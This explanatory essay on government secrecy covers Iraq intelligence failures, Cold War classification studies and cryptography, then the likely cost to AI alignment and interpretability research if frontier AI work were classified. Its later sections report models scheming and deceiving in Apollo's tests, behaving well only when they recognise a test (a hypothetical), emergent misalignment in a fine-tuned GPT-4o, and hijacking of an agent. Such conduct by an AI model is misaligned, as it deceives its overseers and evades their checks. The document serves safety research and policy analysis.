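A reader of the public white paper could learn that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the government's leading centrifuge experts. Carelessness may partly explain this. The White House had requested the white paper in May, and officials wrote it separately from the estimate. When they tried to make the two consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the public key judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies'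 views to the public.

There was also a security argument for withholding material. In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet (2002) explained that the CIA wanted to protect its sources and avoid giving Saddam "a blueprint of our intelligence capabilities and shortcomings". Admitting that the agencies knew little about Iraq's weapons would have revealed one such shortcoming. Some centrifuge data also had to stay secret, including a wall thickness that the Energy Department cited and that was still classified in 2005. But naming the Energy Department would not have endangered any source, and most of the evidence about rockets came from Iraq's own declarations and from manufacturers.

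Members of Congress could read the classified estimate but could not quote it in open debate. They voted to authorise the war within days of the white paper's release. The White House declassified extracts in July 2003, after the invasion. When the CIA released a copy of the whole document in 2004, it blacked out almost everything, according to a news report reposted by Artepolítica, and more of the text became public only after another request years later.

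### Curveball

The claim about mobile biological plants rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon agency that handled human sources. The service sent almost 100 of his reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

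The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball. The Pentagon's human intelligence service did not try to check him, because it regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge what he said. Analysts could work out whether the trucks he described would function, but they had no way to find out whether he had ever seen one.

In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim to multiple sources and described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. The three other sources had each supplied a single report. The Pentagon's service had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts started using it again two months later.

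Curveball had attracted warnings for more than two years. A Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and noticed he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 the Germans reported he was "out of control" and that they couldn't find him. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it believed much of what he said but was "not convinced that Curveball is a wholly reliable source".

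CIA weapons analysts saw these warnings but still believed him. Some speculated that the wall was a temporary structure built to fool satellites. Analysts at other agencies, who had no stake in his story, did not receive the CIA's operational messages about him.

In the autumn of 2002, a German official told the head of the CIA division responsible for Germany that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story. He added that his service would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. Compartmentation had kept people who doubted the source from knowing how much depended on him, much as it had kept the clues before 9/11 apart.

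At a heated meeting on 19 December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. A CIA weapons analyst defended Curveball, and the official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst because she knew the case best. The subordinate recalled that James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, then told her that such judgements were for analysts to make. Pavitt did not remember the conversation but said he would have agreed.

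Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief said he had warned Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, beforehand, but both denied it. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, though perhaps in a weaker form than junior officials had. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them, though he had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May.

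### What the two inquiries blamed

The Senate committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats unanimously approved their report in July 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. They concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. They also found that the CIA compartmented its human intelligence too tightly and kept important details about sources from analysts in other agencies who needed them.

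The committee found little sign of outside challenge. According to PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*, the committee also found that managers had not encouraged analysts to question their assumptions or consider alternatives. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the writing of estimates, normally sends drafts to a panel of outside readers, but it skipped this step for lack of time. A senior official there told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have agreed.

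The WMD Commission, chaired by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, put less blame on secrecy. It wrote in *Information Sharing* that poor sharing was "not a central part" of the failure on Iraq. Before 9/11, agencies had held different pieces of the relevant intelligence, whereas on Iraq "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

The commission found that analysts knew too little about their sources. In 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about a supposed uranium sale to Iraq. The agency's report of his trip identified him only as "a contact with excellent access" who had no established reporting record. Analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from several people or from one person repeating himself. Foreign intelligence services made this worse by sharing reports but not sources' identities, so several countries could unknowingly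 rely on the same person and appear to confirm one another. The CIA began writing fuller source descriptions in September 2004.

The commission's verdict fits the dispute over the tubes better than it fits the case of Curveball. Most of the agencies in that dispute had seen the Energy Department's arguments and rejected them. But many people who relied on Curveball did not know that he was nearly the only source or that his handlers doubted him.

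### An open check on the evidence

International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They included staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes and reports to the UN Security Council. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, as the Energy Department had argued.

The estimate also included a report that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that supposedly recorded the deal. State Department analysts suspected a forgery that month. CIA weapons analysts didn't obtain copies until months later, and even then they kept briefing officials on the alleged deal without checking whether the documents were genuine. On 28 January 2003, President Bush cited British intelligence that Iraq had sought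 uranium in Africa.

The United States gave the documents to the IAEA in February, and the agency's staff soon recognized them as fakes. The forger had cited an outdated law, given officials the wrong titles and dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were fake. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

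Besides its openness, the IAEA had the advantage that its staff could visit Iraqi factories and question engineers, which the CIA could not. But checking a date against a calendar required no special access, and American officials had been able to do so since October. ElBaradei's public statement also gave the CIA a strong reason to settle the matter quickly, but it did not stop the war, which began less than two weeks later.

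### Would more openness have changed the estimate?

The agencies might well have made the same mistake without any secrecy. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far more advanced than they had thought, and they were determined not to be fooled again. Analysts came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. Other countries' intelligence services believed he still had them, and so did many of his own generals.

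Time pressure probably mattered less. The officials who wrote the estimate told the WMD Commission that extra weeks would not have changed the main judgements. But the government's expert committee on foreign nuclear programmes never met to discuss the tubes in the weeks before the agencies agreed the text, despite several attempts to arrange a meeting. Meeting might at least have produced a clearer account of the dispute.

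The evidence about political pressure is harder to judge. Every analyst the commission interviewed denied changing a judgement because of it. However, an Energy Department analyst admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The department rejected the strongest evidence for the programme but still endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding it, partly because of the reports about African uranium. CNN (2004) reported that senators disagreed about whether analysts had been under pressure. The commission had no authority to investigate how the White House used intelligence, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that its report therefore could not show whether White House pressure had caused the problem.

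Shared assumptions best explain why the agencies believed Iraq had weapons, but they explain less well why such poor evidence survived for so long. A rocket engineer could have compared the tubes with a Medusa rocket whatever she believed about Saddam, and fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had used the same alloy in rockets.

The dispute about the tubes leaked to the press in September 2002, and that month David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector, published doubts about the CIA's view. He could not see the classified test results, and the doubters in government could not openly support him. His work had little visible effect. More openness would probably have weakened the claims about the tubes and the mobile plants. But it might not have changed the belief that Iraq had chemical weapons, which rested largely on satellite images and gaps in Iraq's accounts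 of its old stocks, and it might not have prevented the war.

### The limits of internal dissent

Nearly every important claim had competent critics inside the secret system. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, and CIA operations officers were right about Curveball. The State Department called the African uranium reports "highly dubious". The Air Force doubted, correctly, that Iraq had designed its new drones mainly to spread germs or chemicals.

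The dissenters lost partly because agencies had equal votes regardless of expertise. A senior intelligence official complained to the WMD Commission that on a nuclear question the FBI counted for as much as the Energy Department. The estimate named the dissenters, but the commission warned that a phrase like "most agencies believe" could obscure that a dissenting agency knew more about the subject than the majority. The CIA, a party to the argument, was also the main channel to senior officials. It told them that other agencies disagreed about the tubes, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story.

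A classified AI programme could easily repeat this. Suppose that its interpretability researchers find signs that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, while the teams that built and tested the model disagree. The official who decides whether to deploy it reads that "most teams" consider it safe, but not that the dissenters are the only people who have examined its internal computations. In open research the dissenters could publish their evidence for outsiders to test, but here they could appeal only to people with clearances, many of whom would work for the managers who had overruled them.

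Internal critics are still worth having. In its written dissent, the State Department warned every official who read the estimate to the end, and the dissent later helped investigators establish what the agencies could have known. The WMD Commission recommended setting up groups "licensed to be troublesome", whose job would be to argue against the prevailing view. It considered them an incomplete remedy because analysts also had to test their own hypotheses as they worked. Standing panels of cleared scientists could bring in people from outside the agencies, but their members would need access to the raw evidence, and officials would have to listen to them.

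Critics met resistance even when they were right. In late 2003 a CIA analyst who had investigated Curveball's story in Iraq reported that it was false. By his account, his office director accused him of "making waves", and the agency's weapons centre later asked him to leave. In a survey the following April, 17 percent of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The figure was 23 percent across the CIA's whole analytical directorate, so the problem went beyond Iraq. By March 2005 the CIA's own analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had not published a correction.

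## What does secrecy do to scientific and technical progress?

The agencies that misjudged Iraq's weapons had one question to answer by a deadline. Scientists work over years and build on results from people they may never meet, so secrecy can harm their work for much longer before anyone notices. In 1970 a group of scientists, several of whom had worked on secret weapons, warned the Pentagon that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good.

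### The Seitz task force

In late 1969, the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, set up a Task Force on Secrecy (Defense Science Board, 1970). Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired it. Its members included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb.

The task force's "guess" was that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and it advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information. Rivals could steal a secret or discover it for themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union both went to great lengths to keep their hydrogen bomb work secret, yet Britain and China soon built their own bombs. The task force gave no data for either figure.

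It also thought the Pentagon could classify perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information by keeping fewer things secret, and for shorter periods. Officials could then guard the rest more strictly. The 90 percent figure was also a judgement, not based on a count of documents.

The task force judged what to protect by how close the work was to production. It wanted basic research and most early development to be open, and thought secrecy was most useful once a design approached the "blueprint" stage. Other scientists will probably discover a basic result anyway, and many people at home can use it in the meantime. A detailed drawing or special manufacturing technique is useful mainly to someone about to build the same thing, who would need time to work it out independently.

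In AI, the nearest equivalents to blueprints are a model's weights and the exact settings used to train it. Most interpretability findings would count as research under this rule. Alignment methods are harder to categorize, because a training recipe that makes a model follow instructions reliably is also a production technique.

The task force made an exception for serious weaknesses in systems already in use. It wanted to keep these secret, particularly until someone had fixed them, but said that secrecy must not stop people from recognising or repairing them. Both the exception and this condition would apply to a working method for getting past a model's safeguards.

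The task force was worried about special access programs because they excluded too many competent people. It examined one, codenamed Eighth Card, and decided that the restrictions should never have applied. It also heard that secret laboratories were struggling to recruit the most brilliant scientists, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. Secrecy was probably not the only reason for the recruiting problem, because the Vietnam War had made military work unpopular on campuses.

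### Did openness speed up these fields?

The task force said microwave electronics, computing and nuclear reactors had advanced faster after the government released secret research. It also cited the transistor, which had been developed openly from the start. It gave each example only a sentence and no measurements.

Britain and the United States made opposite choices about whether to keep their early electronic computing machines secret. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in February 1946. That summer the university taught a course on computer design. Maurice Wilkes came from Cambridge to attend, then went home and built EDSAC, which ran its first programs in 1949. Britain already had an electronic machine, Colossus, which had been breaking German codes since early 1944. The government kept it secret until the 1970s, and its engineer, Tommy Flowers,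 could not tell anybody what he had built.

Colossus still had some influence. Max Newman, who had run the codebreaking section that used it, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester, where in 1948 his colleagues ran the first program stored in a computer's memory. He could not describe Colossus, but he knew that large electronic machines worked. ENIAC was also a better model for other designers because it could do many kinds of calculation, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why it had more influence than Colossus.

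Bell Laboratories announced the transistor in 1948, licensed it widely and taught other companies how to make it. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) credited this free exchange with giving the United States its great lead in electronics and computers. But the armed forces also paid for much of the early development and bought many of the first transistors. No country developed transistors in secret on a similar budget, so there is no comparison to show how much openness contributed.

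Reactors fit the task force's argument less well. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) describes how a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva opened up the technology of fission reactors. Congress had allowed private companies to own reactors only the year before, and the government was starting to subsidise them, so the release coincided with new money and customers. The pressurised water reactor, used in most of the world's nuclear power stations, came out of the US Navy's secret submarine programme. Secrecy did not stop the Navy from developing a good design, although openness probably helped others use it.

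### Secret programmes that worked

Quist's chapter *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* acknowledges the "outstanding success" of many secret American research projects in the Second World War, including radar and the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell when it gets near its target.

The Seitz task force explained this by noting that most of the best American scientists and engineers worked full-time on secret defence research during the war, so even a closed project could draw on a wide range of talent. By 1970 most of them had little or nothing to do with the military. If that is right, the damage from secrecy depends on how many of the competent people work on the secret projects.

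The prediction of mediocrity proved wrong. In the 1970s Lockheed secretly developed the first stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar. One of its engineers used equations from a book that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962. The Soviet Union had given its rival a basic result, while the Air Force kept the first operational stealth aircraft out of public view until 1988. Both facts support the task force's view that secrecy works better for designs than for research. The case also shows that publishing basic research can seriously harm a country's interests.

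Stealth aircraft are well known only because the government eventually chose to reveal them, so the public record can't show how often secret research succeeds.

### Fusion before and after 1958

Controlled fusion, which is not on the task force's list, is a better test of secrecy's effects than reactors because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began secret research on it in the early 1950s and later made their work public together. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. To do this in a power station, physicists must heat a gas to many millions of degrees and hold it in place with magnetic fields. All three countries found that the hot gas kept escaping from the field.

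In January 1958, as the secrecy was being relaxed, British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, because it had produced neutrons, which fusion gives off. Within months a different group at the same laboratory measured the neutrons and showed that they came from instabilities in the gas. ITER's *Sixty years ago* concludes that fusion research was "doomed" if national laboratories pursued it in secret. ITER, an international fusion project that depends on sharing, has an interest in that conclusion. The people who caught the mistake also worked inside the British programme, although they had not built ZETA.

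That September the three countries presented their research at a second Geneva conference. ITER's *60 years ago* quotes the writer Robin Herman, who found that the scientists shared "a parallel history of frustration". Each programme had spent years discovering difficulties that the other two already knew about. Fusion laboratories then multiplied at universities and national institutes, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

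The benefit became clearest ten years later. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported far better results from a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, but many Western physicists doubted their temperature measurements. The Soviet laboratory invited a British team to Moscow, and in 1969 the team used a laser to confirm the temperatures. American laboratories soon began building tokamaks, and Princeton converted its main machine into one. The three governments could hardly have arranged such a check in the mid-1950s.

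Openness led fusion researchers to abandon weak designs and copy good ones sooner, but the physics remained very hard. Decades after the Geneva conference, no fusion power station was supplying electricity.

### What happened to 11,000 secret inventions

The histories of these fields cannot separate the effect of openness from the effect of money. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, came closer to doing so by studying patents. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered that more than 11,000 patent applications be kept secret, including many on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

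Gross, an economist at Duke University, identified 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents because most stayed secret after 1945. He measured later invention by counting how often newer patents cited the once-secret ones.

He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, which later received more citations than average. He therefore used the date the secrecy orders ended. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical class, then checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

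Across all patents, Gross found no clear effect of secrecy on whether anybody later cited them. But among inventors without wartime research contracts, the secret patents filed in 1945 were almost 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, then faded. Gross concluded that secrecy had deprived these fields of a generation of follow-up inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

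He found no detectable effect on citations for government research contractors. This may be because they could ask permission to show secret inventions to military suppliers, or because they had a customer for their work.

Some companies also left the affected fields. Gross's estimates imply that a company whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than one with no secret applications. The gap was almost as large ten years later. It came mostly from small companies and those without research contracts.

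Secrecy orders took away the right to a patent and often the chance to sell the product, so companies may have left because they could not make money. People rarely patent alignment research, so that part of the harm has little bearing on it. The missing follow-up inventions are more relevant, but patent examiners added most of the citations, so a citation shows that a related invention came later, not that its inventor had read the earlier patent.

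The secrecy orders also kept the inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. New technical words from the secret patents were no more common in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. How much the orders harmed American invention overall is still unknown, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

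Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to agree on a secret key first. Public-key cryptography lets a recipient publish one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keep secret a second key that unlocks it.

In a toy example, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, which is also 3. To send her the message 4, somebody cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Her private number is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. Somebody who knows only the published numbers has to split 33 into its two primes to find the 7. This is easy with 33, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

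James Ellis, who worked for the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, argued in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found ways to build one. Cocks worked out a version of the method above in 1973, and Williamson found a different method in 1974. The British government released their papers only in 1997. By then, academics who knew nothing about the papers had made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a more general form of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials.

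GCHQ's lead therefore lasted about four years for one method and two for the other, which fits the Seitz task force's guess quite well. The agency told the NSA but did little else with either method, because computers were slow and governments already had couriers to deliver keys. Williamson put off writing up his work because he had no proof that it was secure.

Academics had the same doubt, so they tried to break one another's systems. Shamir broke an early rival to RSA in 1982. In 1977 the inventors of RSA had challenged readers of *Scientific American* to decode a message protected by a 129-digit number, and about 600 volunteers found that number's prime factors in 1994. Engineers learned from results like these which methods to avoid and how long a key needed to be. By the mid-1990s web browsers were using RSA to protect payments.

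The two groups differed in their aims as well as their openness. Academics and companies wanted to protect messages between strangers, which GCHQ had less reason to do. The secret agencies did eventually use public-key methods, for example in an NSA secure telephone in the late 1980s.

Another secret from the same period lasted much longer. By 1974 IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, later called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published the technique only around 1990. The NSA and IBM used their knowledge to strengthen a public encryption standard, but other designers spent about 15 years building ciphers without knowing about the attack. How long secrets last can vary widely around a five-year average, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will last.

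### The attempt to restrict academic cryptography

The academic discoveries alarmed the NSA, which was used to having the field almost to itself. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that the society's cryptography meetings might violate export controls on weapons. Stanford University's lawyers could not promise to protect Hellman's students, so he presented their papers himself. The secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device followed in 1978. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over part of Adleman's funding from the National Science Foundation, which pays for much academic research. Adleman objected because he feared the agency would classify his results.

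The dispute ended in a compromise. From the early 1980s, researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication and negotiate changes, but they kept the right to publish. The National Academies doubted that this would work in many other fields, because cryptography was an unusual case. The voluntary arrangement was much milder than the clearances and first look at findings that the NSA was reportedly considering for AI companies in December 2026.

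### The Corson report

Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA and later became deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting in January 1982 that it was hard to find a fair balance between science and national security. His speech set off a wide debate, according to Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation then funded a National Academies panel on the question, which Corson chaired.

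The panel was mainly concerned with whether the Soviet Union was building better weapons with the help of American universities. It concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, some of it damaging to national security. But it saw no documented example of a critical loss that came directly from open scientific communication. Legal purchases of equipment, espionage and illegal trade had all done more harm. The panel thought Soviet weapons designers might also be slow to learn of new science, because their system was so secretive and compartmented.

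Like the Seitz task force, the panel worried more about practical know-how, which people pick up by working on a project for months and can rarely learn from a paper. It preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy. Its members came largely from the scientific world and had reason to favour openness, but they accepted that the government should classify some university research.

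The panel wanted no restrictions at all on university research unless it involved a technology that met four conditions:

- it was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
- it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

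If China took the place of the Soviet Union, some frontier AI research would probably meet the first three conditions. The fourth is doubtful, because Chinese developers were reportedly only months behind American ones in late 2026. A safety finding would also often fail the third condition, unless it revealed a weakness or made a model more useful to an army.

The panel proposed milder controls for the few cases that met all four conditions but didn't warrant classification. For example, the government could have 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

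### What remains of NSDD-189

The Reagan White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the policy, these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the research, and it should consider whether classification is needed before awarding the money.

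This protects researchers from vague demands to keep quiet about unclassified work. It also leaves officials with a hard choice, because most universities refuse classified work or do it only off campus. If an agency classified an interpretability project it was funding at a university, the project would probably have to move or end.

The directive allows other restrictions, such as export controls, if a statute provides for them. A commentator in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* called this exception a loophole soon after the directive appeared.

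Later administrations kept the policy but did not always follow it. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon placed more restrictions on unclassified research. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reports that in June 2008 a senior official told the department's agencies to stop imposing them. The Federation says another official repeated the instruction in almost the same words in 2010.

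The directive was still in use in 2026. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, cites the directive's definition of fundamental research in its rules for judging grant proposals. The same rules forbid the department to fund university research whose purpose is to work with anyone on several government lists, which include many Chinese companies and institutions. A researcher who has written papers with someone from a listed institution in the past five years can still get funding, but the department will require steps to reduce the risk.

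Congress ordered part of this ban in the defence laws for 2025 and 2026, so that part fits the directive's exception for statutes. The department added more lists through its own memorandum, which is harder to reconcile with a policy against restricting the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified research. Officials could reply that the researchers remain free to publish and that the government may choose what it funds. But restricting who may work together can also limit who checks the results. In 2026 the Department of War ordered some universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August and end the problematic ones.

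The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open and promises to reduce overclassification that keeps experts from taking part, but it sets no target for doing so. It also calls for tighter research security, including automated checks on proposals.

NSDD-189 protects a university group that studies AI models on a federal grant. It does not cover research that OpenAI and Anthropic fund themselves, so it did not protect those companies when the NSA asked them to pause their work on cryptography.

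## What would alignment and interpretability research lose if frontier AI work were classified?

People outside an AI company help make its models safer by reading what it publishes, testing its models, telling it where it has gone wrong, and sometimes going to work for it. Classification would interrupt all four. The damage would depend on what the government classified, because much interpretability research uses only models that anyone can download.

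### A reversal about single neurons

A neuron in an AI model combines the numbers it receives into a single output. Researchers once hoped to understand a model by working out what each neuron responds to. But in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same one. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to split these mixtures of concepts into cleaner parts.

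In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleague Chris Olah had misread the circuit they used in 2020 to introduce superposition. Cammarata had studied the network, InceptionV1, at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He and Olah had thought the network was storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, but no later neuron does so.

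He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. In the last layer, where he had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network, 99 to 100 percent were now easy to interpret. He then estimated that in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

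In a related paper that Anthropic published on 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. They measured both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron adds the word "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. Those triggers would look unrelated without the output measurement. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

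The two results point the same way, but neither replicates the other because the groups used different models and measures. Other researchers were less impressed. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a summary of the magazine's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

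### Results that reach outside readers

On 10 November Goodfire published a technical paper to support the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. If the model relies mainly on so few neurons at any moment, a person or an automated tool has far less to examine.

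Eighteen days later, in its first post on the forum LessWrong, a group called inneratom-ai reported testing the same claim on 23 models (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). The group kept Goodfire's 2.9 percent as the limit and measured the share of neurons each model needed to stay within it. The share fell as models grew, which supports Goodfire, but the number of neurons rose. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest needed about 286,000.

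The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure left out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few specialised sections, called experts, and to one shared expert that is always on, which Goodfire had left out. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 percent. That is still a small share, so the finding holds in a weaker form. This matters for safety because the largest models most need checking, and they apparently have the most to interpret at each step. The re-test is also new, and inneratom-ai asked Goodfire to point out any mistakes.

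They needed Goodfire's method, its numbers, and the weights of the models, all of which were public. No official would have known to put them on an access list, so they would not have seen a classified paper with the same omission.

Publishing research also gives rivals the results. Leiphone (2026), a Chinese technology site, had covered Cammarata's essay by 16 October. In this case knowledge flowed in both directions, since Goodfire's evidence came largely from Chinese models.

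### Outside testers and unreleased models

Some faults can't be found by reading papers because they appear only when somebody tests the model itself. Apollo Research, a British group that looks for deception in AI models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic included the results in its May 2025 report on the model. Apollo found so much scheming and deception in its test scenarios that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic had noticed related problems in its own tests and reported that further training had largely fixed them before release. Apollo may therefore have confirmed a problem more than it revealed one, but customers could read an outsider's assessment as well as the company's.

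A second case from 2025 had a more direct effect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and found two new security flaws. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

If frontier AI work were classified, US government testers with clearances could go on finding flaws in a secret model and reporting them to its developer, but other companies with similar agents might not hear about the flaws. Apollo would need clearances before it could test anything, and these would be hard to get because most of its staff are in London and US agencies normally clear only American citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute has a better chance of access because the British and US governments already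 exchange secrets, but it would need a specific agreement.

Outside tests could continue even if a government classified a model's weights. For tests like Apollo's, the tester needs to send the model text and read its answers, and perhaps its reasoning, which a company could allow without sharing the weights. The tester would still need permission to publish the result, and an official might see a description of how a model deceives people as a vulnerability that should be kept secret.

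### Criticism that returns to developers

In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, described a fault that OpenAI had not reported. The researchers used the company's commercial service to train its model GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with concealed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave people when asked about unrelated subjects. It did this about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions.

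Four months later, researchers at OpenAI published an explanation. They found a pattern inside the model that resembled a villainous character, showed that strengthening or weakening it changed the behaviour, and reported that a little further training on good examples largely reversed the damage. By November 2026 Anthropic was using the same kind of model as test material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared deliberately corrupted models with their originals, neuron by neuron, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour.

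Betley's group found the fault in GPT-4o without having its weights or a description of how OpenAI had trained it. They needed a paid account and the freedom to publish. OpenAI then explained the cause, which outsiders could not do because only its staff could look inside the model. If the government had classified GPT-4o, outsiders could not have found the fault. If it had classified only OpenAI's interpretability work, they could have found the fault but would not have learned its cause.

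Outsiders also criticise the methods themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. The statistics were at fault, because anyone who runs enough comparisons will find a few striking results by chance. Interpretability has a similar weakness, since several popular methods give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against definite alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

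Goodfire's November paper includes a comparison with random directions, which is roughly this kind of control, though Goodfire's researchers may well have thought of it themselves. A secret laboratory could run such controls too. But a team that had told officials it could read a model's intentions would have an incentive not to run them, and few people outside the team could ask for them.

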